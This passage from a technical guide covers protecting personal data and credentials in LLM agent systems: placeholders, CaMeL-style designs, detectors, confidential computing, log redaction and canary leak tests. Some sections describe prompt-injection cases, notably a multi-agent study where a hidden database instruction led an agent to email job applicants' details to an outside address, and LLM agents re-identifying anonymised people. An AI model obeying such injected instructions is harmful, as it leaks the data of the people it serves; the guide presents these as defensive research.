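The software should restore values as late as possible. In tests reported in *BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026), 51.0% of protected values were readable in the agent's context when the system restored them while the agent was still planning. That fell to 1.6% when the system waited for an authorised tool to run, though its helpfulness score was 0.11 points lower.

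For the fourth step, the agency has to decide which tools, and which of their arguments, are permitted to receive each type of value. Otherwise, as with placeholders for API keys, an injected instruction could get the real value inserted into a message to a stranger. The agency also has to protect the table, since anyone who copies it can reverse every replacement.

### One path and one key

Xia and Park illustrate the choice of placeholder with a file path and the cloud key that appeared in a list of running programs. The table shows both under four treatments and under the mixture that SlotGuard uses. The key and the fake values are made up, and the labels are shortened.

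| Treatment | File path | Key inside a command |
|---|---|---|
| None | `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` | `${AZURE_OPENAI_KEY:-7c1e90ab42d8f635}` |
| Generic redaction | `PATH` | `${AZURE_OPENAI_KEY:-API_KEY}` |
| Typed label | `__vg_PATH_5d20__` | `${AZURE_OPENAI_KEY:-__vg_API_KEY_91be__}` |
| Fake value of the same format | `/Users/maria/orion/legal/memo_17.pdf` | `${AZURE_OPENAI_KEY:-b83f02de917a64c0}` |
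| SlotGuard | `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf` | `${AZURE_OPENAI_KEY:-b83f02de917a64c0}` |

Generic redaction replaces every path with the same word. If a folder holds three files, the model can't indicate which one to open, and the software can't determine which path to restore.

Each typed label is unique, so the software can replace it with the original value. But the label hides from the model that a file is a PDF or sits in a folder called "legal", and the model may treat the label as a blank that somebody forgot to fill in. The provider can also see from the label that an API key was there.

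A fake value fits wherever the original did, so commands and addresses keep the right form. SlotGuard replaces keys with fake ones. In file paths, it hides the user, the company and the revealing part of the file name, but keeps the folder and the file type.

Fake values can mislead a model when its answer depends on the real value. In an example from *SurrogateShield* (2026), a system replaces a tenant's name, social security number and address before a model drafts a letter to her landlord, then restores the originals in the draft. It leaves the landlord's surname unchanged. The fake address moves the tenant from Arizona to Washington State. That does no harm in the letter, but if she had asked how much notice the law requires, the model would have answered for the wrong state.

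Some fake values keep part of the original's meaning. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) shifts dates by a secret number of days. If a model books a hotel for the night after a flight, the booking date will be right once the software reverses the shift. But the model may misjudge whether the trip falls on a weekend or in the holiday season.

### How SlotGuard tracks and restores values

SlotGuard, published in July 2026, runs between the harness and the model provider. It gives each path, hostname or email address an identifier that it calculates as follows:

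identifier = HMAC(session key, type ‖ value)

HMAC is a standard function that mixes a secret key into a fingerprint of some data. The bars mean that SlotGuard joins the type and the value. A path keeps the same identifier throughout a session, so the model can follow it from turn to turn. The next session uses a new key, which produces a different identifier. Without a key, someone could fingerprint every likely email address and look for a match.

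SlotGuard replaces each secret with a random string of the same length, prefix and character set. The replacement reveals only the secret's format, although the surrounding text may reveal more.

A secret can reappear in another form, so replacing exact matches isn't enough. A program might print the key above as `7c1e90ab` on one line and `42d8f635` on another, and neither half looks like a key. SlotGuard keeps a graph of the session that links each protected value to pieces of it, simple variations on it and later references by keyword, but not to paraphrases.

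Before restoring a path, SlotGuard checks that the placeholder is in its table, has the expected type and points to a location the task may use. It also rejects placeholders accompanied by characters a shell could interpret as a new command. It restores a secret only when a local tool call needs it, and passes it to the program without writing it to the transcript. If the model invents a string that looks like a key, SlotGuard treats it as ordinary text.

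### SlotGuard's results

Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 synthetic sessions and checked what would have reached the provider. They then gave four models 200 short workflow tasks.

| Treatment | Planted credentials leaked | Tasks completed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.5% to 100% |
| Generic redaction | Not measured | 2.5% |
| Typed labels | 23.5% | 20.5% to 38.5% |
| Fake values alone | 23.5% | Not measured |
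| SlotGuard | 0% | 89.5% to 100% |

Both figures are 23.5% because all 200 split credentials, out of 852 credentials in total, leaked under both treatments. Labels and fakes therefore protected every credential that appeared whole, and the graph accounts for the entire drop to zero. Operators whose tools often wrap or cut long lines need the graph most.

SlotGuard also removed all 20,814 characters that the researchers had marked as sensitive in 9,229 file paths. Task success was the same as with the unprotected transcript for two of the models and within two percentage points of it for GPT-5.4. With DeepSeek-V3.2, success fell from 100% to 89.5%. The cleaning took about 14 millionths of a second per turn.

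All of these data were synthetic or replayed. A second test used file names from a benchmark of office work, but the models only had to pick the right file, and the 160 test items came from 40 files. Nobody tried to reconstruct the hidden values from the data left visible.

The zero also depends on detection, because SlotGuard doesn't replace values it fails to detect. In a test with 30 file names, its fast rules found 40% of the sensitive ones. A small local model raised that to 100%, but took about three-quarters of a second per check, so it is optional. SlotGuard also missed one of 24 awkward inputs, the standard location of the administrator's private login key. Xia and Park warn that SlotGuard can't stop an injected instruction from sending data out through a tool.

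### When a placeholder no longer matches

Restoration is a search for a known string, and it fails if the model changes the string. Suppose a hotel's booking system expects a username and password joined by a colon and encoded in Base64. The model has the password only as `PASSWORD_1`. It does the encoding itself and writes:

```text
agency:PASSWORD_1  ->  YWdlbmN5OlBBU1NXT1JEXzE=
```

The software looks for `PASSWORD_1` in the tool call, doesn't find it, and sends the encoded string unchanged. The hotel's system decodes it and rejects the login. Replacement also fails if a payment page has four boxes for the card number and the model splits a 16-digit fake among them, because none of the four pieces is in the table.

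The system in *PromptGraph* (2026) leaves a placeholder unresolved if the model has rewritten it. This is safer than guessing, because a wrong guess could put one customer's passport number into another's booking. But an unresolved placeholder can still cause harm if it is a realistic fake value. An airline's form may accept a fake passport number in the right format, leaving the traveller to discover the error at the airport. A label such as `PASSPORT_1` would fail the form's format check. Labels are therefore better for values where an unnoticed error would do serious harm, and the harness should stop any call that has something else where a placeholder should be.

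The agency can prevent most of these failures by having the tool transform the values. If the login tool accepts `PASSWORD_1` and encodes the password after restoring it, the model doesn't need to alter the placeholder. The scan of tool results then has to catch the encoded password too, in case the hotel's error message includes it.

### Passing values by reference

A model that only has to move a value from one tool to another can write a short program to do it, without reading the value or its placeholder. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (2025) recommends this mainly to save tokens. With ordinary tool calls, a model that copies a meeting transcript into a sales database has to read the whole transcript and write it out again. A program can instead pass the transcript between variables in the sandbox, and the model sees only what the program prints or returns.

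For the travel agency, such a program could be:

```python
record = crm.get_traveller("traveller_1")
result = airline.add_passport(booking, record.passport_number)
print(result.status)
```

The passport number stays out of the context, and because there is no placeholder, neither detection nor restoration can fail. The weak point is that the model decides what to print. If the airline rejects the request, the obvious way to investigate is `print(record)`, which puts the whole record into the transcript.

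Anthropic therefore suggests a second layer for sensitive work. The harness replaces email addresses, phone numbers and names with placeholders before any output reaches the model, and restores them when the data go to another tool. The article gives no leak rates for this arrangement. Anthropic also warns that running model-written code requires a secure sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls do not need.

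### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, takes the decision about printing away from the model. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes the whole program in advance. An interpreter then runs the program, and the planning model never sees what the tools return. When a step requires somebody to read text, the program calls a second model that has no tools. The following program is adapted from an example in *CaMeLoT* by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026):

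```python
email = get_email("hotel confirmation")
address = query_ai_assistant(
    f"Find the hotel's contact address in: {email}", EmailAddress)
send_email(address, "We will arrive after midnight.")
```

The planning model wrote `address` without knowing what it would contain. The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks those records against the operator's rules before each tool call. For example, a rule could stop a program from emailing a passport number to anyone except the airline.

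CaMeL is designed to stop injected instructions, and it hides data from the planning model for that purpose. The second model still reads the full email, including any passport number or medical detail in it, and whoever runs that model can read it too. To protect privacy, the agency has to separate values that code can pass along unchanged, as in the passport program, from text that a model must interpret. If it wants to keep that text in-house, it has to run the second model on its own machines.

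Values can also leak when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinator's program inserted the summary into a sentence addressed to the messaging agent. That agent treated the sentence as its user's request, so its planning model read everything in it, including an instruction the researchers had hidden in the database. The agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

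The researchers propose sending instructions and data separately, so that the receiving planner sees only a variable's name. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. Even without an attacker, an agency that splits bookings among several agents needs this separation to keep passport numbers out of the messages they pass to each other.

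Hiding values from the planner makes an agent less flexible. A CaMeL program can choose between branches that the planner included, but it can't add a step because of something in an email. FIDES, the Microsoft system that hides data behind variable names, lets the planner open a variable but then restricts what the agent may do. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss in task completion from such designs at up to 30% on the AgentDojo benchmark. They argue that this comparison is unfair, because an unprotected agent needs a person to approve its risky actions and the benchmark doesn't count those interruptions.

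CaMeL also uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens for the median task, with GPT-4o. Browser and desktop tasks are harder still, because the plan has to cover in advance whatever might appear on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the average plan for such tasks contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The loss in completed tasks seems to be shrinking, though. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it fell as models improved and was modest for the strongest ones they tested.

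### Finding personal data in free text

Free text such as an email has no labelled fields like `passport_number`, so a detector has to find the sensitive values before placeholders can replace them. Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic records in 25 languages for *REDACT* and tested five detectors on 1,000 of them. Presidio, Microsoft's widely used open-source tool, combines text patterns with a small language model. GLiNER and the OpenAI Privacy Filter are models trained to mark names and similar items. The other two are general-purpose models instructed to list personal data.

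| Detector | Highly sensitive details found | Overall score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 7% | 0.195 |
| GLiNER | 42% | 0.320 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 57% | 0.512 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 0.597 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 0.636 |

F1 combines the share of details a detector finds with the share of its findings that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The highly sensitive group includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth, so the detail about the traveller's knee belongs in it. Presidio also found only 2% of partial mentions, such as initials or the last four digits of a number, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%.

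The two best detectors run on their makers' servers, so using them means sending a model provider the full email, which is what the agency wants to avoid. The Privacy Filter has only 1.5 billion parameters and its weights are public, so the agency can run it locally, but its quality varies widely with the text. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an independent evaluation, reports an F1 of 0.855 on one synthetic collection. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports 0.587 on sample texts supplied with the filter. Dates caused 44.5% of the false alarms, and the filter most often missed addresses outside the English-speaking world. A travel agency would run into both weaknesses daily. A published score is therefore a poor substitute for testing the filter on the agency's own emails.

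### What hiding does to the answers

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, replaced names, places and similar details in eleven benchmarks with numbered labels, then restored them in the answers. Average scores fell by 2.3 percentage points for the weakest of their five models and by up to 6.9 for one of the strongest. All five models are now old. The effect varied widely between benchmarks. GPT-4o mini lost little or nothing on a test of reasoning about long stories, but its score on questions about retrieved documents dropped from 0.80 to 0.32.

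The form of the label mattered here too. On the story test, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered labels, 0.58 with plain categories such as "[CITY]", and 0.52 with blanks. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no difference.

Several of the wrong answers came from hiding things that weren't private. In one question, the detector labelled the Earth and the Sun as locations, and the model picked the wrong explanation of a solar eclipse. In another, it hid two exchange rates, and the model concluded that the euro had fallen when it had risen. A travel agent would make similar mistakes if a detector replaced Lisbon, Toronto and the fares with labels.

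TVM's results support the same conclusion. The DeepSeek model completed 84.17% of the hospital tasks when TVM replaced only the sensitive part of a field, compared with 52.33% when it replaced the whole field. With MiniMax-M2.5, the figures were 76.83% and 6.17%. Both versions used plain handles as placeholders, so a model can evidently work without realistic fakes if the text around the value is kept. However, narrow replacement exposed a protected value in 7% to 12% of runs in the shopping test, compared with 0.67% for whole-field replacement. The agency can hide whole fields in records the model barely uses and reserve narrow replacement for text the model has to understand.

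### When the surrounding facts identify the person

Suppose the detector works perfectly and the model receives this email:

> PERSON_1 is the chief engineer of the harbour bridge and has to be in Toronto on 12 February to give evidence about it. She hasn't been able to bend her left knee since her operation.

The bridge has one chief engineer, and her name is probably on the web, so anyone who reads the transcript can identify her and learn about her operation.

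Language models have made this kind of search cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their real identities. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users and misidentified 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. These users had never tried to hide, so they were easier to find than most.

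Interviews that Anthropic partly redacted before publishing are a harder case. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used ordinary models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to the interviewees' published work. Lermen and colleagues identified nine of 33, though they couldn't fully verify the matches.

People can still be identified after identifiers are removed from their transcripts. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) used 53 of the Anthropic interviews in which an earlier attack had identified the interviewee. After Presidio had cleaned the transcripts, three attacking models still identified between 26 and 40 of the people. When AURA also rewrote the telling details, the models identified between zero and seven, and about three-quarters of the useful information survived. AURA first gives the original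 text to a model that searches the web, so it is better suited to publishing transcripts than to keeping them from a provider.

*RAT-Bench* by Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) tests protection against re-identification when text reveals identifiers in different ways, using invented people based on US census data. An attack succeeded if it recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or narrowed the possible matches to fewer than five people. Presidio cut the success rate from 100% to 41% when the text stated identifiers plainly, but the rate with Presidio was still 77% when they were written in unusual ways. When the text only implied them, the rate was 30% with Presidio and 32% with no protection.

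Operators can't easily measure this problem automatically. Ma and colleagues had people read text in which their system had replaced the sensitive values, and the readers could still infer the facts in 24% to 53% of cases, down from 100%. The replacement had appeared to leave the facts intact when evaluated with a word-overlap measure and with a language model as judge.

A working placeholder protects a passport number well because nobody can work out the number from context. Context can reveal facts about a person, however. To protect the information about the engineer's knee, the travel agency also has to keep the bridge and the hearing out of the context, for example by giving the model only the destination, the date and the seat request.

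## Limiting exposure when the model must read the value

Suppose the agency decides that a seat code isn't enough and lets the model read about the traveller's left knee so it can plan the trip around the injury. A placeholder would hide the details the model needs, but the agency can still control how much the model reads, whose computer it runs on and what stays in the records.

### Sending less detail

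The traveller's profile may say that she tore a ligament, had surgery on January 8 at a named hospital and can't bend her left knee until April. To choose her seat, the model needs only "cannot bend left knee, short walks only". The diagnosis, date and hospital make her easier to identify and don't help the model choose.

Strong models can do without most personal details. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5 still gave acceptable answers with 85.7% of the details removed and another 8.6% made vaguer. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, needed 69.7% of them unchanged. The test used ordinary chat messages, so it doesn't show how often a shortened medical note leads to the right seat. The mention of the knee could easily be among the 5.7% of details that GPT-5 needed in full.

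The agency can also send the note to the provider once instead of with every call. Code can take the note from the traveller's profile and put it in a separate request, together with the seat map and the possible connections. The model answers with a flight and a seat, and only that answer enters the main conversation. This works only if the traveller gave the detail on a form, because anything she types into the chat is already in the transcript.

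### Running the model locally

If the model runs on the agency's own computer or the traveller's phone, the note never reaches the provider. Ollama and llama.cpp are free programs that run open models this way. Ollama also has a cloud mode, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), so installing it doesn't guarantee that prompts stay on the machine. The $6,950 computer on Dragos's list, NVIDIA's DGX Spark, also needs someone to maintain it.

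Lower quality may be a bigger drawback of a local model than the price of the hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company runs some models on its devices but sends the most demanding work, including agentic tool use and complex reasoning, to the cloud. A travel agent does both of these, but choosing a seat from a map is a narrow task. A local model could therefore handle the one request that contains the medical note while a cloud model plans the rest of the trip. A small model may need a more detailed note, but the extra detail matters less if the note never leaves the building.

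### How confidential computing works

Providers usually encrypt prompts on the network and on disk. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the prompt still sits in memory as plain text while the model processes it. Whoever controls the server can read it there.

Confidential computing closes this gap with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area in which the processor encrypts the memory with keys that the host's own software never holds. A request works like this:

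1. The provider starts the model server inside a TEE. In the set-up that Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested, an Intel processor protects the main memory, and NVIDIA's hardware extends the protection to the GPUs and the links between them.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it. This signed statement is called an attestation.
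3. The agency's harness checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker. It also compares the fingerprint with the one published for software that outsiders can inspect.
4. The harness encrypts the prompt with a key that only the attested environment can use. If the check in step 3 fails, it sends nothing.
5. Software inside the environment decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the reply for the harness.

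The model still reads plain text, so it works as well as usual. Other methods compute on encrypted data or split the work among several parties so that the prompt is never decrypted, but *OTRO* (2026) describes them as too slow for interactive use.

The slowdown from a TEE can be small. On NVIDIA's B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of about 1% to 3% with careful configuration and 30% to 40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and did not test whether the protection holds. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable loss, though the larger of the two models tested reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

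### Who offers it

Apple has published the most detailed design. It launched Private Cloud Compute on its own chips in 2024 and has since extended it to Google Cloud, with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. The system must process each request without keeping the data, and administrators have no special access to a running server. Apple's devices send data only to software that Apple has approved, and Apple publishes that software so that researchers can inspect it. Apple says that it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone, and that the Google Cloud version would reach its full protections gradually during a summer preview.

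A travel agency can't simply rent Apple's system for its booking agent. In November 2026, OpenAI began testing a business service, Private Inference, with a small group of customers. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026), prompts and replies stay encrypted inside attested hardware that OpenAI can't look into. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026) reports that the service is in alpha and has no published price. Cohere already sells a similar service to companies and plans to publish the software that serves the model, so auditors can check that it doesn't log or export prompts.

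### Known attacks on confidential computing

An attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software is safe. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack that exploited a flaw in SGLang, the program that served its models inside the TEE. On November 8, the attacker could have watched requests on one server, including those in confidential mode. Miller adds that NEAR AI had never set the password for SGLang's administrative functions, and that a second flaw let outside requests reach them. A volunteer auditor had flagged the missing password in August.

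Some attacks change things that the fingerprint doesn't cover. Before WhatsApp launched a service that summarises messages inside TEEs, the security company Trail of Bits examined it and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. Its report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), describes a configuration file that the system loaded after taking the fingerprint. An insider at Meta could have used the file to load malicious code, and the attestation would still have looked valid. An attacker who broke into one TEE could also have reused its old attestation on a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed both problems. Of the 28, it fully resolved 16, partly addressed four and left eight minor ones unresolved.

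Encryption can also fail at a reseller. Miller reports that in the encrypted service of the reseller Venice, the key for encrypting the model's answer is sent outside the encrypted part of the request. Venice's server rewrites that key each time, so an insider could substitute another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, missed the flaw.

An attacker with physical access to the machine can also steal secrets from it. The Hacker News (2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000 to inspect memory traffic. Researchers used it to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's TEEs, and could then fake the protection of NVIDIA's GPUs. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attacker has to place the device between a memory chip and its slot and also compromise the core of the operating system. These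 requirements rule out a remote thief but not a dishonest host.

The customer therefore needs to know who holds the machine, and an attestation may not show that. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google Cloud's attestations for Intel's and AMD's technologies carried no real endorsement from Google as the operator. Apple deals with this by keeping a tamper-evident list of every Google machine in its system.

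A TEE also protects only servers that use it properly. Miller reports that the Phala server breached in November was running in a developer bypass mode, and that the attack went through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Phala had fixed a different vulnerability five months earlier. Its *Security incident notice* (2026) says that an attacker had added a start-up script to some customers' protected machines, and that the script may have read their decrypted environment variables. Customers who kept API keys in those variables had to replace them.

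### What the TEE leaves to the operator

When it works, confidential computing protects the copy of the value in the provider's memory. It can also keep the value out of the provider's logs if the attested software doesn't log it and nothing outside the trusted execution environment (TEE) receives the plaintext.

Encrypting the medical note does not keep it out of the agency's own logs. The harness has the note in plain text before encrypting it, and gets the model's reply in plain text. It then writes both to the session file and sends them to the monitoring service, as it would with any other provider or a local model.

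### Keeping records for less time

Besides choosing a provider with a short retention period, the agency can delete its own records sooner. If it handles 200 bookings a day and keeps transcripts for 30 days, a thief who copies the archive gets 6,000 transcripts. With a three-day limit, the thief gets 600. The shorter limit doesn't reduce the number of new transcripts stolen by a thief who stays in the system and copies them every day.

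The deletion has to cover backups and exports too. Once the transcript is gone, staff can't investigate a complaint about a trip booked last month, so the agency may want to keep a short record of each decision for longer than the transcript.

According to 凤凰网, a system Anthropic has announced keeps the stored data in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, and sends the customer the results of automated misuse checks. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but the customer pays the cloud company for storage and traffic. With this system, the agency could decide when to delete the data, but it would also have one more archive to protect.

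### Cleaning records as the harness writes them

Redaction at capture means removing a sensitive value before the software writes a log entry or sends a trace. For the seat choice, the agency could record this (the format is made up):

```json
{
  "time": "2027-01-15T10:42:07Z",
  "tool": "choose_seat",
  "need": "need_1",
  "decision": "seat_assigned",
  "reference": "SEAT-48213"
}
```

The handle `need_1` points to the note in the traveller's profile, which only certain employees can open. They can use the reference number to look up the booking and find the seat. A developer can follow what the agent did without learning about her knee. There is no "reason" field, because an entry such as "medical" would reveal that she has a condition.

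As with tool results, the code should build this log entry from a list of permitted fields, so that new fields stay out of the log until somebody decides to include them. This also avoids having to detect medical details in free text, which existing tools do poorly.

The harness has to clean the data before a tracing library or outside service receives it. It also has to clean error messages and crash dumps. The session file is harder to clean because the model may need the note again when the user resumes the session. The harness can save `need_1` in the file instead of the note, then fetch the note from the profile when the session resumes.

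Many companies scan stored files for secrets and remove what they find. If the scan runs every day at 2 a.m. and the harness logs a key at 10 a.m., the key stays readable for 16 hours. By then, the monitoring company and a backup may have copies that the scan doesn't reach.

Scanners also depend on recognisable formats. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, reports that storage keys from the cloud companies Vultr and Lambda Labs have no distinguishing pattern, so GitHub's scanner can miss them. Leaving out the whole field works whatever the key looks like. Scanning is still useful as a second check because it can find values that reached a log by an unexpected route.

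Keeping sensitive values out of logs makes some faults harder to reproduce. If the model picks a bad seat, the developer has to request access to the note to find out why. The agency can accept that delay for medical details, but the delay may be impractical for values that developers need every day.

### What a short expiry protects

Sometimes the model has to read a credential, such as when an agent repairs a broken configuration file or a service returns a new session token. In these cases, the agent can use a short-lived credential.

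Suppose a token lasts 15 minutes and the transcript containing it stays on disk for 30 days. A thief who copies the transcript at a random moment in those 30 days has about a 1 in 2,900 chance of getting a live token. A permanent key in the same transcript would work whenever the thief copied it, and would keep working after the transcript was deleted.

This calculation applies to theft from an archive. The result looks much worse for the agency if somebody steals the token as soon as it appears. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a honeypot, a set of decoy servers meant to attract attackers, that offered fake Amazon credentials in web files. On August 29, 2026, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets and tried to use them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds. On September 3, a machine in Brussels took another set and used it after ten seconds. A 15-minute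 token would have had almost 15 minutes left before it expired.

All attempts to run a model failed because the decoy accounts had a rule that denied everything. Narrow permissions therefore help immediately, before the token expires. An agent can't realistically use a token that lasts less than ten seconds for a task that takes several minutes.

The honeypot timing comes from one campaign that automatically searched web servers, whereas a thief with many stolen transcripts would first have to find the keys in them. In Dragos's study, which is a closer comparison, the attacker tried some keys from stolen prompts within hours. Many 15-minute tokens would probably have expired by then, but "within hours" could include a few minutes. The honeypot is still relevant to agents because its attacker's list of target files included `.claude.json` and Cursor's MCP settings.

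Short-lived tokens need some care:

- The refresh token must stay out of the transcript too, or the short expiry achieves little.
- Code outside the model should issue the replacements. In *Security Issue* (2026), a Cursor user reports that an agent replacing old credentials generated a new production secret in a shell and displayed it in the chat.
- A long task may outlast its token, so the harness has to renew the token without restarting the booking.

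Expiry doesn't protect personal data. A server rejects a token after it expires, but anyone who obtains a record of a knee operation can read it at any time.

### Comparing the choices

None of these measures covers every copy. To limit exposure of the detail about the traveller's knee, the agency could start by sending a short note in a single separate request and keeping only the handle in its logs. Both take little effort, and together they remove most of the copies. A local model or a TEE makes more sense if the agency handles many medical requests or doesn't trust the provider with even the short note.

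| Choice | Main cost | Effect on the agent's work | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send less detail | Time to decide what each task needs | Small with a strong model, unless the note omits something useful | The shortened note, wherever it goes |
| Local model | At least $6,950 for a complete machine on Dragos's list, plus upkeep | Probably worse at complex planning and tool use | The agency's own transcripts and logs |
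| Confidential computing | About 1% to 3% of throughput if well configured; few providers | None from the encryption, but fewer models to choose from | The agency's records; flaws in the attested software; physical attacks |
| Shorter retention | Less evidence for old complaints and faults | None during the booking | Everything until deletion, and anything already copied |
| Redaction at capture | Changes to the harness; slower debugging | None if a resumed session can fetch the value again | The context, the provider's copies and any log the agency missed |
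| Short-lived credentials | A service that issues and renews tokens | Little, if renewal works | Anything a thief does before expiry; all personal data |

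## Testing for leaks and responding to one

After redesigning its booking tool, the travel agency needs evidence that the passport number stays away from the model. It can repeat the earlier search with fake values, which mapped where copies go, to test the claim that the number never appears in any text that the harness sends to the model or that the model writes. One recorded request containing the number would disprove that claim.

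### A canary for each route

A value can reach the model by several routes, so the agency plants a different canary on each one. Chen and colleagues planted their mock credentials in environment variables, in configuration files and in the arguments that a skill's documentation asked for. An agent that handles bookings has more routes than that:

| Where the canary starts | What the tester runs | Where the canary should arrive |
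|---|---|---|
| API key in the vault | An ordinary booking | The airline's test system |
| Card number typed on the private card page | A booking that needs a new card | The payment processor's test system |
| Passport number in the customer's profile | A booking that the airline rejects, then a retry | The airline's test system |
| Passport number in the airline's record | A question about an existing booking | The code behind `get_booking` |
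| Passport number in an email | A task that needs the rest of the email | The local table of placeholders |
| Database password held by the proxy or tool | A coding agent repairing a failed connection | The test database |

The test then goes as follows:

1. Decide what counts as a leak before the first run. The vault should contain the key, but a recorded request to the model should not.
2. Create new canaries for every run, and list each one with its route and the time. Check that none of them already appears in the places to be searched.
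3. Record everything that passes between the harness and the model provider.
4. Run the tasks in the table. Let some sessions grow until the harness summarises them, resume others the next day, and export a few transcripts. Each of these events copies text through different code.
5. Confirm that each canary arrived where it should.
6. Search the recordings, then every store in the inventory.

*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) used a similar list and the same check for earlier matches. Its canaries had 122 random bits, so an accidental match was practically impossible. But a passport number in the form P0000000 has only ten million possible values, so a large log may contain the same digits by chance. The tester should read the text around each hit before calling it a leak.

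The same researchers tested software that runs models on a user's own computer. They recovered prompts from memory after the model had answered, and clearing the memory removed only some of what was left. Some applications also saved prompts to disk as plain text. In llama.cpp, a flaw let one logged-in client restore another client's saved conversation in all 200 trials. If the agency sends medical notes to a local model, it therefore also has to search the memory and files of the server running that model.

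### Encoded and split values

Software often changes how a value is written when it stores or sends it, so an exact search for a secret can miss a copy that anyone could easily decode. *scan-for-secrets 0.1* (Willison, 2026) describes a small tool that searches a folder for each secret the user supplies, in both plain and escaped forms. Willison built it because he publishes transcripts of his Claude Code sessions and worried that one might contain an API key.

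Suppose the canary is the password `kT9=x&4"mQ`:

| Form | What the log contains | Does scan-for-secrets check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | `kT9=x&4"mQ` | Yes |
| JSON | `kT9=x&4\"mQ` | Yes |
| Web address | `kT9%3Dx%264%22mQ` | Yes |
| HTML | `kT9=x&amp;4&quot;mQ` | Yes |
| Base64 | `a1Q5PXgmNCJtUQ==` | No |
| Split over two lines | `kT9=x` and `&4"mQ` | No |

The PyPI page for *scan-for-secrets* also lists doubled backslashes and escaped non-English characters. A canary made only of unaccented letters and digits looks the same in all these escaped forms, so it can't test whether the search handles them. Passwords used as canaries should include some punctuation.

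Base64 needs more care because it encodes three bytes at a time, so a value's encoded form depends on what comes before it. If a login tool encodes `agency:` and the password together, the string in the table won't appear. The tester has to decode each Base64 string and search the decoded text.

To find split values, the tester can remove everything except letters and digits from the model's output before searching it for the planted secret, or canary, as Feng and Stiller (2026) did in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*. They also decoded Base64 once. Removing the other characters lets the search find a card number printed in groups of four, but not a secret whose two halves have other words between them, so the tester should also search for pieces of the canary. A piece with eight random letters and digits is long enough to make a chance match very unlikely.

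scan-for-secrets skips binary files, so it won't search screenshots or most database files, and it skips the `.git` folder that holds a project's version history. Some scanners can unpack more. The one in Mondoo's *Decoding and Validating Secrets* decodes Base64 and gzip, a common compression format, but only if the user turns that option on.

Most commercial scanners look for secrets that nobody has listed. Semgrep's *Secrets Story* reports that the rules these scanners use to avoid false alarms make them miss valid keys for many popular services, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They are useful for finding forgotten keys, but a canary test should search for the exact planted values.

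### Checking that the test could have found a leak

If a booking fails before the tool fetches the passport number, a search of the transcript for that number will find nothing, even if the design would have leaked it. This is why Kenney and colleagues included a call to GitHub that had to succeed.

The positive control here is the arrival of the canary at the airline's test system. Together with the search, it gives four possible results:

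| Canary reached the airline | Canary found in the model's text | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | This run passes |
| Yes | Yes | The design leaks |
| No | No | The run shows nothing; repair the tool and repeat it |
| No | Yes | The design leaks, and the tool is also broken |

The recording and the search need controls too. The tester can put a harmless marker in the customer's message, where the model is supposed to see it. If the marker is missing from the recorded requests, the recorder isn't capturing all the traffic.

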